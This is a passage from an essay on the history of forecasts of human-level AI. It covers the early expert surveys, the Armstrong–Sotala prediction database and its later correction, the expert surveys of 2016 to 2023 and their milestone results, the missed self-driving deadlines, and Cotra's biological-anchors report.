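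Moravec had predicted that developers would train programs on large central computers, using huge sets of examples, and then copy the results into many smaller machines. Developers of deep learning later did much the same. Faster computers therefore helped produce better programs as well as run them, which is the strongest point in favour of hardware extrapolation. Yet Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS was an estimate of the power needed to run a finished mind, and did not include the training needed to create one.

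### AI under other names

AI researchers had become less ambitious. In a 1991 paper, Rodney Brooks complained that they had retreated into specialised subproblems and wrote that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more." Moravec wrote in 1998 that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades, and thought a few centuries more believable.

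*AI By Any Other Name* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 2005) said that putting "AI" in a product's name had become the best way to kill the product. Vendors therefore dropped the label and went on selling programs that detected credit-card fraud or protected networks. The magazine *AI Expert*, founded during the boom in 1986, closed in 1994. Even when five robots completed a 132-mile desert course in October 2005, *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (New York Times, 2005) described AI as a field that "for decades has overpromised and underdelivered".

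According to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, much AI research was no longer called AI. Programs that applied hand-written rules came to be called "business logic" in the 1990s. IBM did not regard its successful work on speech recognition as AI, although DARPA had classified its own speech programme that way in the 1970s. Neural-network researchers had held their own conference since 1987, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the main American AI meeting. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

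Researchers avoided the name "artificial intelligence" partly because of stigma, but also because many specialists in pattern recognition had never belonged to the AI community and others felt unwelcome among researchers who preferred logic and rules. Some people kept using the name. The standard textbook of 1995 was called *Artificial Intelligence*, and IBM used the term for Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011.

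Futurists meanwhile continued to discuss human-level AI. In *ANNOUNCEMENT*, a mailing-list message, Bostrom (1998) introduced the first issue of the Journal of Transhumanism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits. The message included an invitation to join the World Transhumanist Association and the abstract of Moravec's paper on computers and the brain. Moravec was a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon, a leading centre of AI, but he published his forecast in a new futurist journal.

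A small group of researchers still worked directly on human-level AI and held their own conferences. They called their goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), which distinguished it from the narrow programs most of their colleagues were building. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) wrote in *How long until human-level AI?* that the goal now occupied "only a fraction of the field's efforts".

### The first surveys since 1972

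In 2006, the organisers of AI@50 asked participants when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% "never". At most 18% expected it within fifty years, compared with 59% in Michie's 1972 survey.

The fall is too large to ignore, but the poll is poor evidence of what experts thought. Nobody knows how many people answered, and Muehlhauser suspects that many were students. DARPA had paid for several dozen graduate students and postdocs to attend. Some respondents may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness, which would explain some of the "never" answers. The veterans of the 1956 workshop disagreed. McCarthy thought human-level AI likely but not certain by 2056, Oliver Selfridge did not expect it by then, and Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not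 that far off.

Three years later, a survey at the AGI-09 conference in Washington produced much earlier dates. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports the answers of 21 participants. Eleven were in academia, including six PhD students, and 17 of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates of 2020 for a 10% chance of a machine passing the Turing test, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Respondents had chosen to attend a conference about building general intelligence, so they were probably more optimistic than most AI researchers.

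| Survey | Who answered | What they were dating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Conference participants, number unknown | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 41% after 2056, 41% never |
| Bruce Klein, 2007 | 888 people online | AI surpassing human-level intelligence | Most within about fifty years |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 conference participants | Passing the Turing test | Median 2040 |
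| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | Conference participants | Human-level machine intelligence | Median 2050 |

Klein was a futurist, and AI Impacts describes his respondents only as "friends". The last survey, *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), also had a small, self-selected group of respondents, who gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2150.

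Goertzel and colleagues' results broadly agreed with Klein's. They wrote that their results also agreed with those of AI@50, but 82% of the answers there were "more than 50 years" or "never". Respondents were also asked about different events, and a machine might pass a conversation test long before it could simulate every aspect of intelligence. Because both the respondents and the wording changed between 2006 and 2009, the earlier dates predicted in 2009 are not evidence that researchers in general had become more hopeful.

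The AGI-09 survey also asked what would happen if the field received $100 billion a year, although a typing error reduced this to $1 billion on some questionnaires. The predicted dates changed by only a few years. Many respondents thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers. This conflicts with Moravec's view that a shortage of money had held AI back for decades by keeping its computers weak. Several respondents pointed out that Japan's Fifth Generation project had been well funded and had failed, and some feared that so much money would slow the work by making researchers spend their time on fundraising and administration. Goertzel and colleagues thought the answers were probably sincere, because the respondents would have been among the first to benefit from the money.

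## The database of 95 predictions and the "15 to 25 years away" pattern

The best-known test of the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away used a spreadsheet of 257 predictions made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled it for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute reduced each of those to a single year, and he and Kaj Sotala published the results in 2012.

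Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts contradicted one another too much to be reliable, that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and that both groups favoured dates 15 to 25 years away. Later checks undermined the comparison with non-experts and made the preference for 15 to 25 years look less striking.

### One year for each prediction

Very few of the statements gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by a named year. In *AI Timeline Predictions*, his first account of the data, Armstrong (2012) admits that some of his choices in interpreting them were "somewhat arbitrary". When someone had written "within thirty years", he used the surrounding text to decide whether this was a range or a final date. This decision could move a prediction into or out of the 15-to-25-year cluster. For example, "within forty years" becomes a prediction for 20 years ahead if it is read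 as a range, but falls well outside the cluster if it is read as a deadline.

Other errors came from the way the compilers collected the data. AI Impacts found several predictions of 70 years in the spreadsheet, all from one group. Someone had apparently asked the group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The spreadsheet included only those who chose the first answer, so the figure of 70 came from the question and is weak evidence of what the group believed.

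### The peak at 16 to 25 years

Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 of the predictions "expert" and 33 "non-expert". Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. Twelve of the 95 predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. Half of the rest were for 15 to 30 years ahead, and the numbers then tapered off, apart from a small rise at 50 years.

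Almost two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the 15-to-25-year peak, and gaps of fifty years between experts' dates were common. This spread is better evidence of unreliability than the peak is, because two dates fifty years apart cannot both be close to right. Armstrong and Sotala recommended "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any timeline prediction. One reader of Armstrong's post added that the range should widen in both directions, and warned that people who merely distrust the experts tend to substitute their own guesses.

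Armstrong and Sotala described the peak as weak evidence that experts prefer to predict human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The usual explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the researcher wrong within his or her current career.

Armstrong had set out to check a slightly different stereotype, that people put any new technology 20 to 30 years away. The data did not quite fit, but he noticed that a range of 15 to 25 years would, and the paper tested that range as the folk theory. Choosing a range after seeing the data makes a peak look more impressive than it is, because any collection of predictions that thins out at both ends has some ten-year range with more predictions than the others.

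AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* finds weak evidence that people tend to predict AI in about 20 years, and little evidence that a bias causes this. Even a real tendency need not be a bias. AI Impacts points out that some reasonable beliefs keep AI the same number of years away as time passes. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each year brings a 3% chance of human-level AI. The chance that it has still not arrived after n years is 0.97 to the power n, which falls to one half after about 23 years. If human-level AI has not arrived and the forecaster still believes the 3% figure, their median forecast will be about 23 years away, whether the year is 1965 or 2005. A critic could fairly reply that the forecaster should have lowered the 3% after forty years without success, but the unchanging distance alone does not show that the forecaster chose it for convenience.

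### Predicting AI for the end of one's own life

Wishful thinking could also produce a pattern, because people who hope that superhuman AI will save them from death may expect it to arrive just in time. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab suggested this in a 1993 talk about colleagues who hoped to copy their minds into computers. She compared the dates people had predicted for this with the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched. She did not write up the talk or keep the data.

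In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly later turned the idea into a "law" named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity, here meaning the arrival of superhuman AI, and found that about half named a date before the forecaster's death. However, he assumed that everyone would live to 100, which gives a forty-year-old a sixty-year window, so the result does little to support the law.

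Armstrong and Sotala tested the stricter version, that people predict AI for about the time they expect to die. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) were for a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In an earlier count, Sotala assumed people live to 80 and found that 31 of 65 predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 after it. Kelly's looser version also fails on those figures, because it requires most predictions to fall within the forecaster's lifetime.

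A second test, using the edited data, gives the same result. If people predicted that human-level AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, each extra year of age would shorten the forecast by about a year. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the number of years until the predicted date, which is practically zero. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law may still hold for mind-copying, because that would save a person from death more directly than human-level AI would. These tests are evidence against one personal motive for predicting early dates, but they don't show whether people do so to win grants.

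### The misread column

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have a column for how the forecaster had reached the prediction, with entries such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The entry "expert authority" appeared for 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had called expert. Sotala suggested that they must have mistaken this entry for a label of who was an expert, and both men agreed that their finding was based on an error.

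"Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert relied on intuition alone, or that a non-expert relied on experts. Experts who offered a model or an argument were therefore grouped with the non-experts. Moravec, Kurzweil, Good, Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber appeared in both groups. Ben Goertzel, who worked on general intelligence, was among the non-experts. The experts included Brad Darrach, the Life reporter whose quotation Minsky denied.

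Grace saw only about ten obviously doubtful labels among the 95, but thought they were enough to make the result of little use as evidence about experts. By then, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had repeated the claim that the groups did not visibly differ.

Grace had no time to redo the analysis with proper labels, but AI Impacts had already sorted forecasters by the work they did. Armstrong used those groups to replace the faulty comparison:

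| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---:|---:|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong still saw a clear tendency to predict 10 to 25 years in every group except the last, but he warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". AI Impacts counted 13 AGI researchers, so 54% of them is seven people. The 13% in the last group is probably one person.

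The new figures also make the peak less striking. In the original data, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) fell within a ten-year range. After the regrouping, the same share fell within a 15-year range. Part of the change may come from AI Impacts' edits to the data.

For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median predicted date of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Experts' predictions therefore differed from those of outsiders, though the difference does not show which group was right.

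Among predictions made before 2000, the median date for human-level AI was 1988 for AI researchers and 2031 for futurists. Much of this 43-year gap may come from when the two groups made their predictions. Many of the AI researchers made theirs very early, so they would have named earlier dates even if they looked about as far ahead as the futurists did.

### Why failed predictions look short

By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions had failed, most of them made before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. Armstrong and Sotala plotted how many years away the failed predictions had put human-level AI and saw an "uncanny similarity" to the expert and non-expert predictions. They thought recent forecasters were likely making the same mistakes as their predecessors.

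AI Impacts found a flaw in this reasoning. A prediction can fail only after its date has passed, and short predictions reach their dates first. Suppose that every year from 1980 to 2009, one person predicts human-level AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. If there is still no human-level AI at the start of 2010, the 90 predictions look like this:

| Years ahead | Predictions made | Failed | Still open |
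|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The failed predictions were for dates about 13 years ahead on average, and the open ones for dates about 23 years ahead. Forecasters' behaviour had not changed in the thirty years before 2010, but someone comparing the two groups that year might have concluded that forecasters used to be rash and had since grown cautious.

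If forecasters' habits stayed the same over time, the failed predictions should have shorter timelines than the full set. Armstrong and Sotala found that the two sets looked about the same. Taken at face value, this suggests that recent forecasters made fewer long predictions than earlier ones, whereas Armstrong and Sotala inferred that forecasters had not changed. But 15 failed predictions are too few to show a precise distribution, and Armstrong had noticed that they included none of the very long predictions in the full set.

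People made most of the predictions in this collection within about twenty years of one another, and they typically predicted about twenty years ahead. The problem would be small if they had made the predictions centuries apart, because every old prediction would have come due long before anyone made the new ones.

### Before and after 2000

It is safer to compare predictions by when people made them, whether or not they have failed. AI Impacts did this after cleaning the collection. It removed duplicates, survey summaries, statements that were not about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added some predictions that the compilers had missed, bringing the total to 65.

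Predictions made before and after 2000 looked similar. For any number of years ahead, the share of forecasters expecting human-level AI within that time differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The correlation between the year of a prediction and how many years away it put human-level AI was 0.13, so later forecasters put it only slightly further away, if at all.

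The exceptions are the six unusually short predictions from before 1980, which had only a one in 64 chance of all falling below the overall median. The selection problem does not affect them, because any prediction made before 1980 for less than 30 years ahead had come due by 2010, and no long predictions from those years were still open.

Still, the 1.6% is probably too low. The calculation treats the six as independent, but the early AI researchers knew one another and shared many assumptions. Long-range predictions from that time may also be missing. Armstrong found none made before the 1990s for more than fifty years ahead, and he noted that early sceptics were very willing to call AI impossible, which gives no date to record. A reader of his post pointed out that recording only a survey's median answer can also leave out long-range predictions. In Michie's 1972 survey, 42% of respondents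 expected to wait more than fifty years.

### Whose predictions these are

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 remaining predictions by who made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, and 18 came from the futurists of the 1990s, who met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4 or kept in regular touch with people who did. He attributed 23 to people whom Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, interviewed in 2011 and 2012. That leaves 19 others, but Muehlhauser lists 29, which would make the total 75.

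Kruel emailed academics and other experts on behalf of LessWrong, an online community that MIRI had created. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the email and the questions. Kruel asked the experts to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress, and to estimate when the chance of AI "roughly as good as humans", or better, at programming, engineering, mathematics and science would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. That description is narrower than human-level AI, because a machine could meet it without being able to do most other things people do.

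AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees, of whom 20 gave dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. Their median dates were 2025, 2035 and 2070. Some interviewees changed the question before answering it. Nils Nilsson, the AI researcher and historian, preferred to predict when machines would do about 80% of human jobs as well as people do. Pei Wang, who worked on general intelligence, took "roughly as good as humans" to mean that a machine would process information on the same principles as a person, even if its abilities were different. A spreadsheet that stores one year per person leaves out these changes.

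AI Impacts attributes 27 of the predictions to Kruel's interviewees. Muehlhauser's count is lower, possibly because he placed some of them with the futurists. AI Impacts classed ten of Kruel's interviewees as AGI researchers and 13 as other AI researchers. Its whole collection has only 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers since 2000, so most of its evidence on researchers' recent views comes from one interviewer, who asked everyone much the same question over about two years.

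A median of 2035, given in 2011 or 2012, is 23 or 24 years ahead, which is within the 15-to-25-year peak. But these people all answered at nearly the same time, so nobody can tell whether they were favoring a particular distance or a particular date. One reader of Armstrong's post redrew his chart with diagonal lines, each marking a single predicted date, and thought he saw four or five groups. The early forecasters mostly expected AI by about 2000. Hardly anyone made a prediction from about 1978 to 1994, and after that most named dates between 2015 and 2063. He was judging by eye, but one would expect this pattern if forecasters shared a few theories about the date, such as the hardware estimates of Moravec and Bostrom.

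The predictions made in 2011 or 2012 for 16 to 25 years ahead have not yet come due, since the earliest is for 2027. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years. If these forecasters are right, much of the cluster that people cite as proof of bad forecasting will have been nearly correct.

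### The gap between statements and surveys

AI Impacts estimates that surveys give median dates for human-level AI roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, probably because those who expect AI soon are the most eager to publish. Armstrong and Sotala had found a gap in the same direction, but they compared statements made mostly in recent decades with survey answers from 1973, so the gap could have arisen because the predictions were made at different times.

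AI Impacts used surveys and statements from closer together in time:

| Survey | Median in survey | Median in comparable statements |
|---|---:|---:|
| AGI-09 | 2040 | 2033 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2050 | 2033 to 2062 |
| Klein | 2050 | 2030 to 2062 |
| AI@50 | 2056 | 2051 to 2062 |
| Bainbridge | 2085 | 2062 |
| Kruel, AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 |

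AI Impacts counted Kruel's interviews both as a survey and as statements, so the two Kruel rows compare nearly the same data. The 11-year gap for AI researchers is therefore weak evidence about who chooses to speak in public. The Bainbridge survey has the largest gap, but its respondents mostly worked outside AI, and AI Impacts had very few statements by such people for comparison.

The AI@50 figure is too early, because most participants chose "more than 50 years" or "never". Their predictions may therefore have been later than those in comparable statements, rather than in line with them.

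The true gap may also be wider than a decade. Kruel wrote to his interviewees and asked for their dates, whereas the author of a book volunteers one. If the interviewees' answers are more like survey answers, much of what AI Impacts calls public statements lacks the bias it was trying to measure. But interviewees could decline, and Kruel asked permission to publish their answers, so they had more reason than anonymous respondents to think about how a date would look.

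A similar gap exists today. Sarma and colleagues compare the forecasts of one to four years, which point to 2027 to 2030, with a median of 2047 in the latest large survey of AI researchers. Publicity does not explain all of this 17-to-20-year difference, because the survey took place in 2023 and asked about machines that outperform people at every task, while the laboratories' leaders often have a less demanding definition in mind.

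### What the collection can say about booms

The collection is too incomplete, and owes too much to its compilers' contacts among futurists, to show whether people made more predictions during booms.

One result in the collection fits the idea that funding leads people to expect human-level AI sooner. All six predictions from before 1980 put it a short time away, and most of them date from the years when ARPA was funding AI generously. But the field was also new then and had no failed forecasts to learn from, which could have made people just as hopeful without any funding. Predictions from the 1980s boom could separate the two explanations, since money was plentiful and the earlier failures were well known, but the collection has far too few of them.

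Most of the remaining predictions were made while AI was out of favour. Of the 59 predictions that AI Impacts sorted by group and period, 41 date from 2000 or later, and the original compilers finished their search in 2012, just as deep learning was beginning to attract attention. The peak at 16 to 25 years therefore mainly reflects what people predicted during a slump, and so does the evidence used to dismiss a prediction made during a boom because "they always say twenty years".

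## Deep learning and the surveys of AI researchers, 2012 to 2023

The contest that AlexNet won in 2012 drew on ImageNet, a database of more than fourteen million images that people had labelled by hand. AlexNet had sixty million adjustable numbers, and its designers trained it in six days on two graphics processors. Networks of this kind had existed since the 1990s, but most researchers preferred methods with better theory behind them. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reasons for the older idea's sudden success, which are that there was now enough labelled data and that graphics processors made the training practical.

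Large internet companies had plenty of data and computing power, and they began buying AI companies to get researchers who could use them. In 2013 Google bought the small company that AlexNet's designers had set up. The next year it reportedly paid more than $500 million for DeepMind, a London laboratory whose stated aim was general intelligence. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* put private investment in AI in 2022 at $91.9 billion, 18 times as much as in 2013 but about a quarter less than in 2021. By then, Chawla and colleagues wrote, only big companies could afford the staff, data and computers for the most advanced work.

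If more funding leads people to predict human-level AI sooner, AI researchers should have given earlier dates as this boom went on. This was the first boom with enough surveys to check this.

### A median that stayed near 2060

Müller and Bostrom carried out the first survey of the period in 2012 and 2013, when the boom had barely begun. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they reported asking four groups of experts about high-level machine intelligence, defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer gave a 50% chance that it would arrive around 2040 to 2050.

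For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote in 2016 to the 1,634 researchers they could reach who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. As in the 2023 survey, they asked most respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked the others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. This definition was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, so the later dates in the 2016 survey do not show that experts had lost confidence.

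Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and published the year in which the average reached 50%. That year is therefore not the median of individual answers. AI Impacts repeated the survey with almost identical questions in 2022 and 2023.

| Survey | Responses | Even odds for every task | Years ahead | Even odds for every occupation |
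|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) first gave the date for tasks as 2059, and later data cleaning moved it to 2060.

Between 2016 and 2022, while investment multiplied, the predicted date for tasks moved one year earlier and the date for occupations moved 26 years later. Another team (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues) surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019, and their results also show little change. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a date of 2060, using a slightly easier definition (more than 90% of economically relevant tasks). The team also asked the original question again of 49 people who had answered it in 2016, and the group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people the shift could be chance, but it is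 hardly what one would expect if rising investment were making researchers more hopeful.

The steady date is also evidence against the old joke. If researchers always said "45 years", the 2022 respondents would have named 2067.

The predicted date for tasks then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months. The 2022 survey closed in August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By the time of the 2023 survey, respondents had also seen GPT-4 and several rival systems. Grace and colleagues had widened the pool of respondents from two publication venues to six, but found no sign that this had much effect on the answers.

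Researchers seem to have shortened their near and distant forecasts by roughly the same proportion. The date for all human tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 38 years away in 2022 to 24 years away in 2023, a cut of 37%. Both surveys also asked about the same 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, and on average those dates moved only one year earlier. But if a milestone was five years away in 2022 and its date moved a year earlier, it was three years away in 2023, a cut of 40%.

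Researchers held their predicted dates steady through most of a decade of rising budgets, then brought them forward when they could try a new product for themselves. Total investment does not explain the timing. According to the AI Index, private investment in AI fell in 2022 and again in 2023, although the part going to generative AI (programs that produce content such as text and images) rose nearly eightfold in 2023. The product and this money arrived so close together that the surveys cannot fully separate their effects.

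In 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2025. The 2022 respondents gave the same chance by 2029, and the 2023 respondents by 2027. Even after ChatGPT, the 2023 respondents thought a very early arrival slightly less likely than the 2016 respondents had.

Low response rates are a reasonable worry with such surveys, and in 2023 about 15% of those invited took part. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. People with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond and expected human-level AI earlier than others did, so this bias makes the published date slightly too late.

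Grace ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025 she described its results as "coming soon", and as of May 2026 AI Impacts had posted nothing newer on its blog. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in April 2026, they still relied on the 2023 answers.

### Tasks, occupations and answers made up on the spot

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations was more than sixty years in all three surveys. Respondents' forecasts for their own job show how odd this is. In 2016 those who had studied in Europe expected it to take 80 years to automate the work of an AI researcher, those who had studied in Asia 109 years, and those who had studied in North America 124 years. Yet the respondents who were asked about tasks gave even odds that machines would do every task, including AI research, better than people within 45 years.

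Scott Alexander suggests in *Through a Glass Darkly* that many respondents had spent their careers on computer vision or robot arms and had no worked-out view of human-level AI, so they came up with a number when asked, and small differences in wording could change it a lot. He compares this to a 2010 American poll in which more people supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals". The 2016 answers partly support his explanation. A third of respondents said they had thought little or very little about when human-level AI might arrive, but 39% said they had thought about it a lot or a great deal.

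*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers from 2023, which vary even more than the published dates. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median respondent said 20 for tasks and 70 for occupations. When asked instead for the chance within a fixed number of years, the median respondent gave 50% within 40 years for tasks and 10% within 50 years for occupations.

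Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations, and used medians where earlier analysts had used averages. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He thinks the questions should be combined but has very little confidence that medians are better than averages. He also found that other people had reported the date for tasks, 2047, far more often than the later date for occupations from the same survey. His 50% date, which comes from another defensible treatment of the same data, is 26 years later than 2047, twice the shift that ChatGPT apparently caused.

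This matters less when comparing one year with another, because the wording stayed almost the same. The predicted dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 on both questions. The direction of that change deserves much more trust than the dates themselves.

### What became of the milestones

The narrower milestones are more useful for judging researchers' foresight, because the predicted dates for many of them have passed. Alexander graded them in 2023 with the help of other judges. The table adds a later result for the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students. The 2016 dates come from the medians that Grace and colleagues published.

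| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
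| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2050 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2019 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2022 | 2027 | not by 2023 |

The 2016 forecasts at first impressed Alexander. He counted six milestones that the experts had expected too early and six too late, and thought they had predicted the date of the history essay, 2023, exactly. But the published median for the essay was 2026, so some of this accuracy depends on how one summarises the answers. On the published dates, AI reached the language and programming milestones in the table early, while laundry and Angry Birds were overdue. The experts misjudged which kinds of task would be easy, as the founders had, but they underestimated progress on language, which the founders had overestimated.

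The 2022 respondents did worse, despite having seen six more years of progress. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than they predicted and none arrived later. They put the poker milestone five years in the future, although a program called Pluribus had met it in 2019. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. That would not explain their forecasts for five other milestones, which they expected to take between four and ten years and which ChatGPT met about three months after the survey.

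Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem of a given difficulty, whenever they are asked. If so, a forecast of "about six years" would look brilliant when made in 2016 and foolish when made in 2022. He checked how far the predicted dates had moved between the two surveys. They would have moved by six years if forecasters had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. The median milestone moved by three years. So the short-term forecasts were partly habit, but the forecast for human-level AI shows little sign of it.

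The largest miss in the table was in mathematics. In 2016 respondents predicted that a machine would not match the best Putnam entrants until 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student had scored 90. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, respondents expected the longest wait, 27 years, for solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving such a problem by 2040 at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

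### Self-driving cars and the winter that did not come

The most visible failed promises of the decade were about self-driving cars. In August 2016 Ford said it would have fully driverless cars in a ride-hailing service by 2021. General Motors planned to launch a robotaxi service in 2019. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 did not expect a machine to be able to do a truck driver's job until 2027.

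All three companies missed their dates, and some investors gave up. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their joint venture, Argo AI, which closed in October 2022. General Motors withdrew from robotaxis at the end of 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on its subsidiary Cruise.

Waymo, which began as a project inside Google, kept going. It opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, and by 2026 it was carrying paying passengers in several American cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles. Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in each car. Driverless taxis thus arrived later than promised, and they work only in areas their operators have chosen, although the companies had spoken as if cars would soon drive almost anywhere. These were predictions about self-driving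 cars, not human-level AI. The episode resembles the earlier booms in machine translation and expert systems, when sponsors paid for one useful task and lost patience when it took too long.

Some observers expected the boom to end in an AI winter, as earlier ones had. In May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a computer-vision researcher, wrote a widely read blog post saying that a winter was well on its way, with self-driving cars as a main piece of evidence. In January 2020 the BBC asked whether the field was on the cusp of one. Chawla and colleagues asked the same question in October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT came out and after what they called nearly ten years of hype. They thought deep learning was very good at fixed problems, such as predicting the shape of a protein, but poor at changing ones, such as traffic or the course of the COVID-19 pandemic. They warned that failure in a flagship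 project like self-driving vehicles could bring on another winter.

The warnings of a winter were reasonable. Self-driving cars were late, and investment dropped after 2021. But a winter happens only when sponsors have nothing else to show for their money, and by 2018 the largest sponsors were using deep learning in products with hundreds of millions of users. Speech recognition and translation on mobile phones depended on it. Google could be disappointed in robotaxis and still want better translation, whereas most buyers of expert systems in the 1980s had no other use for the technology. The largest sponsors also owned the computers on which researchers trained ever larger language models, which kept improving.

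Luck may also have helped. If ChatGPT had arrived three years later, the fall in investment might have been much larger, and the people who predicted a winter would now seem to have been right.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy circulated the most detailed forecast of the period, a draft report of more than 200 pages on when to expect "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 account of the report, notes that this would probably require a machine about as smart as a person. Like Moravec, Cotra started with the brain's computing power, but she also estimated how much computation it would take to train such a machine, which Moravec had left out. Because nobody knew that figure, she used several guesses, or anchors. One was based on the human brain, and another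 on all the computation that animal brains had performed during evolution. She weighted the anchors and, as Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains, reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She then estimated when someone could afford the training, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and more efficient algorithms. Her median estimate for transformative AI was around 2050.

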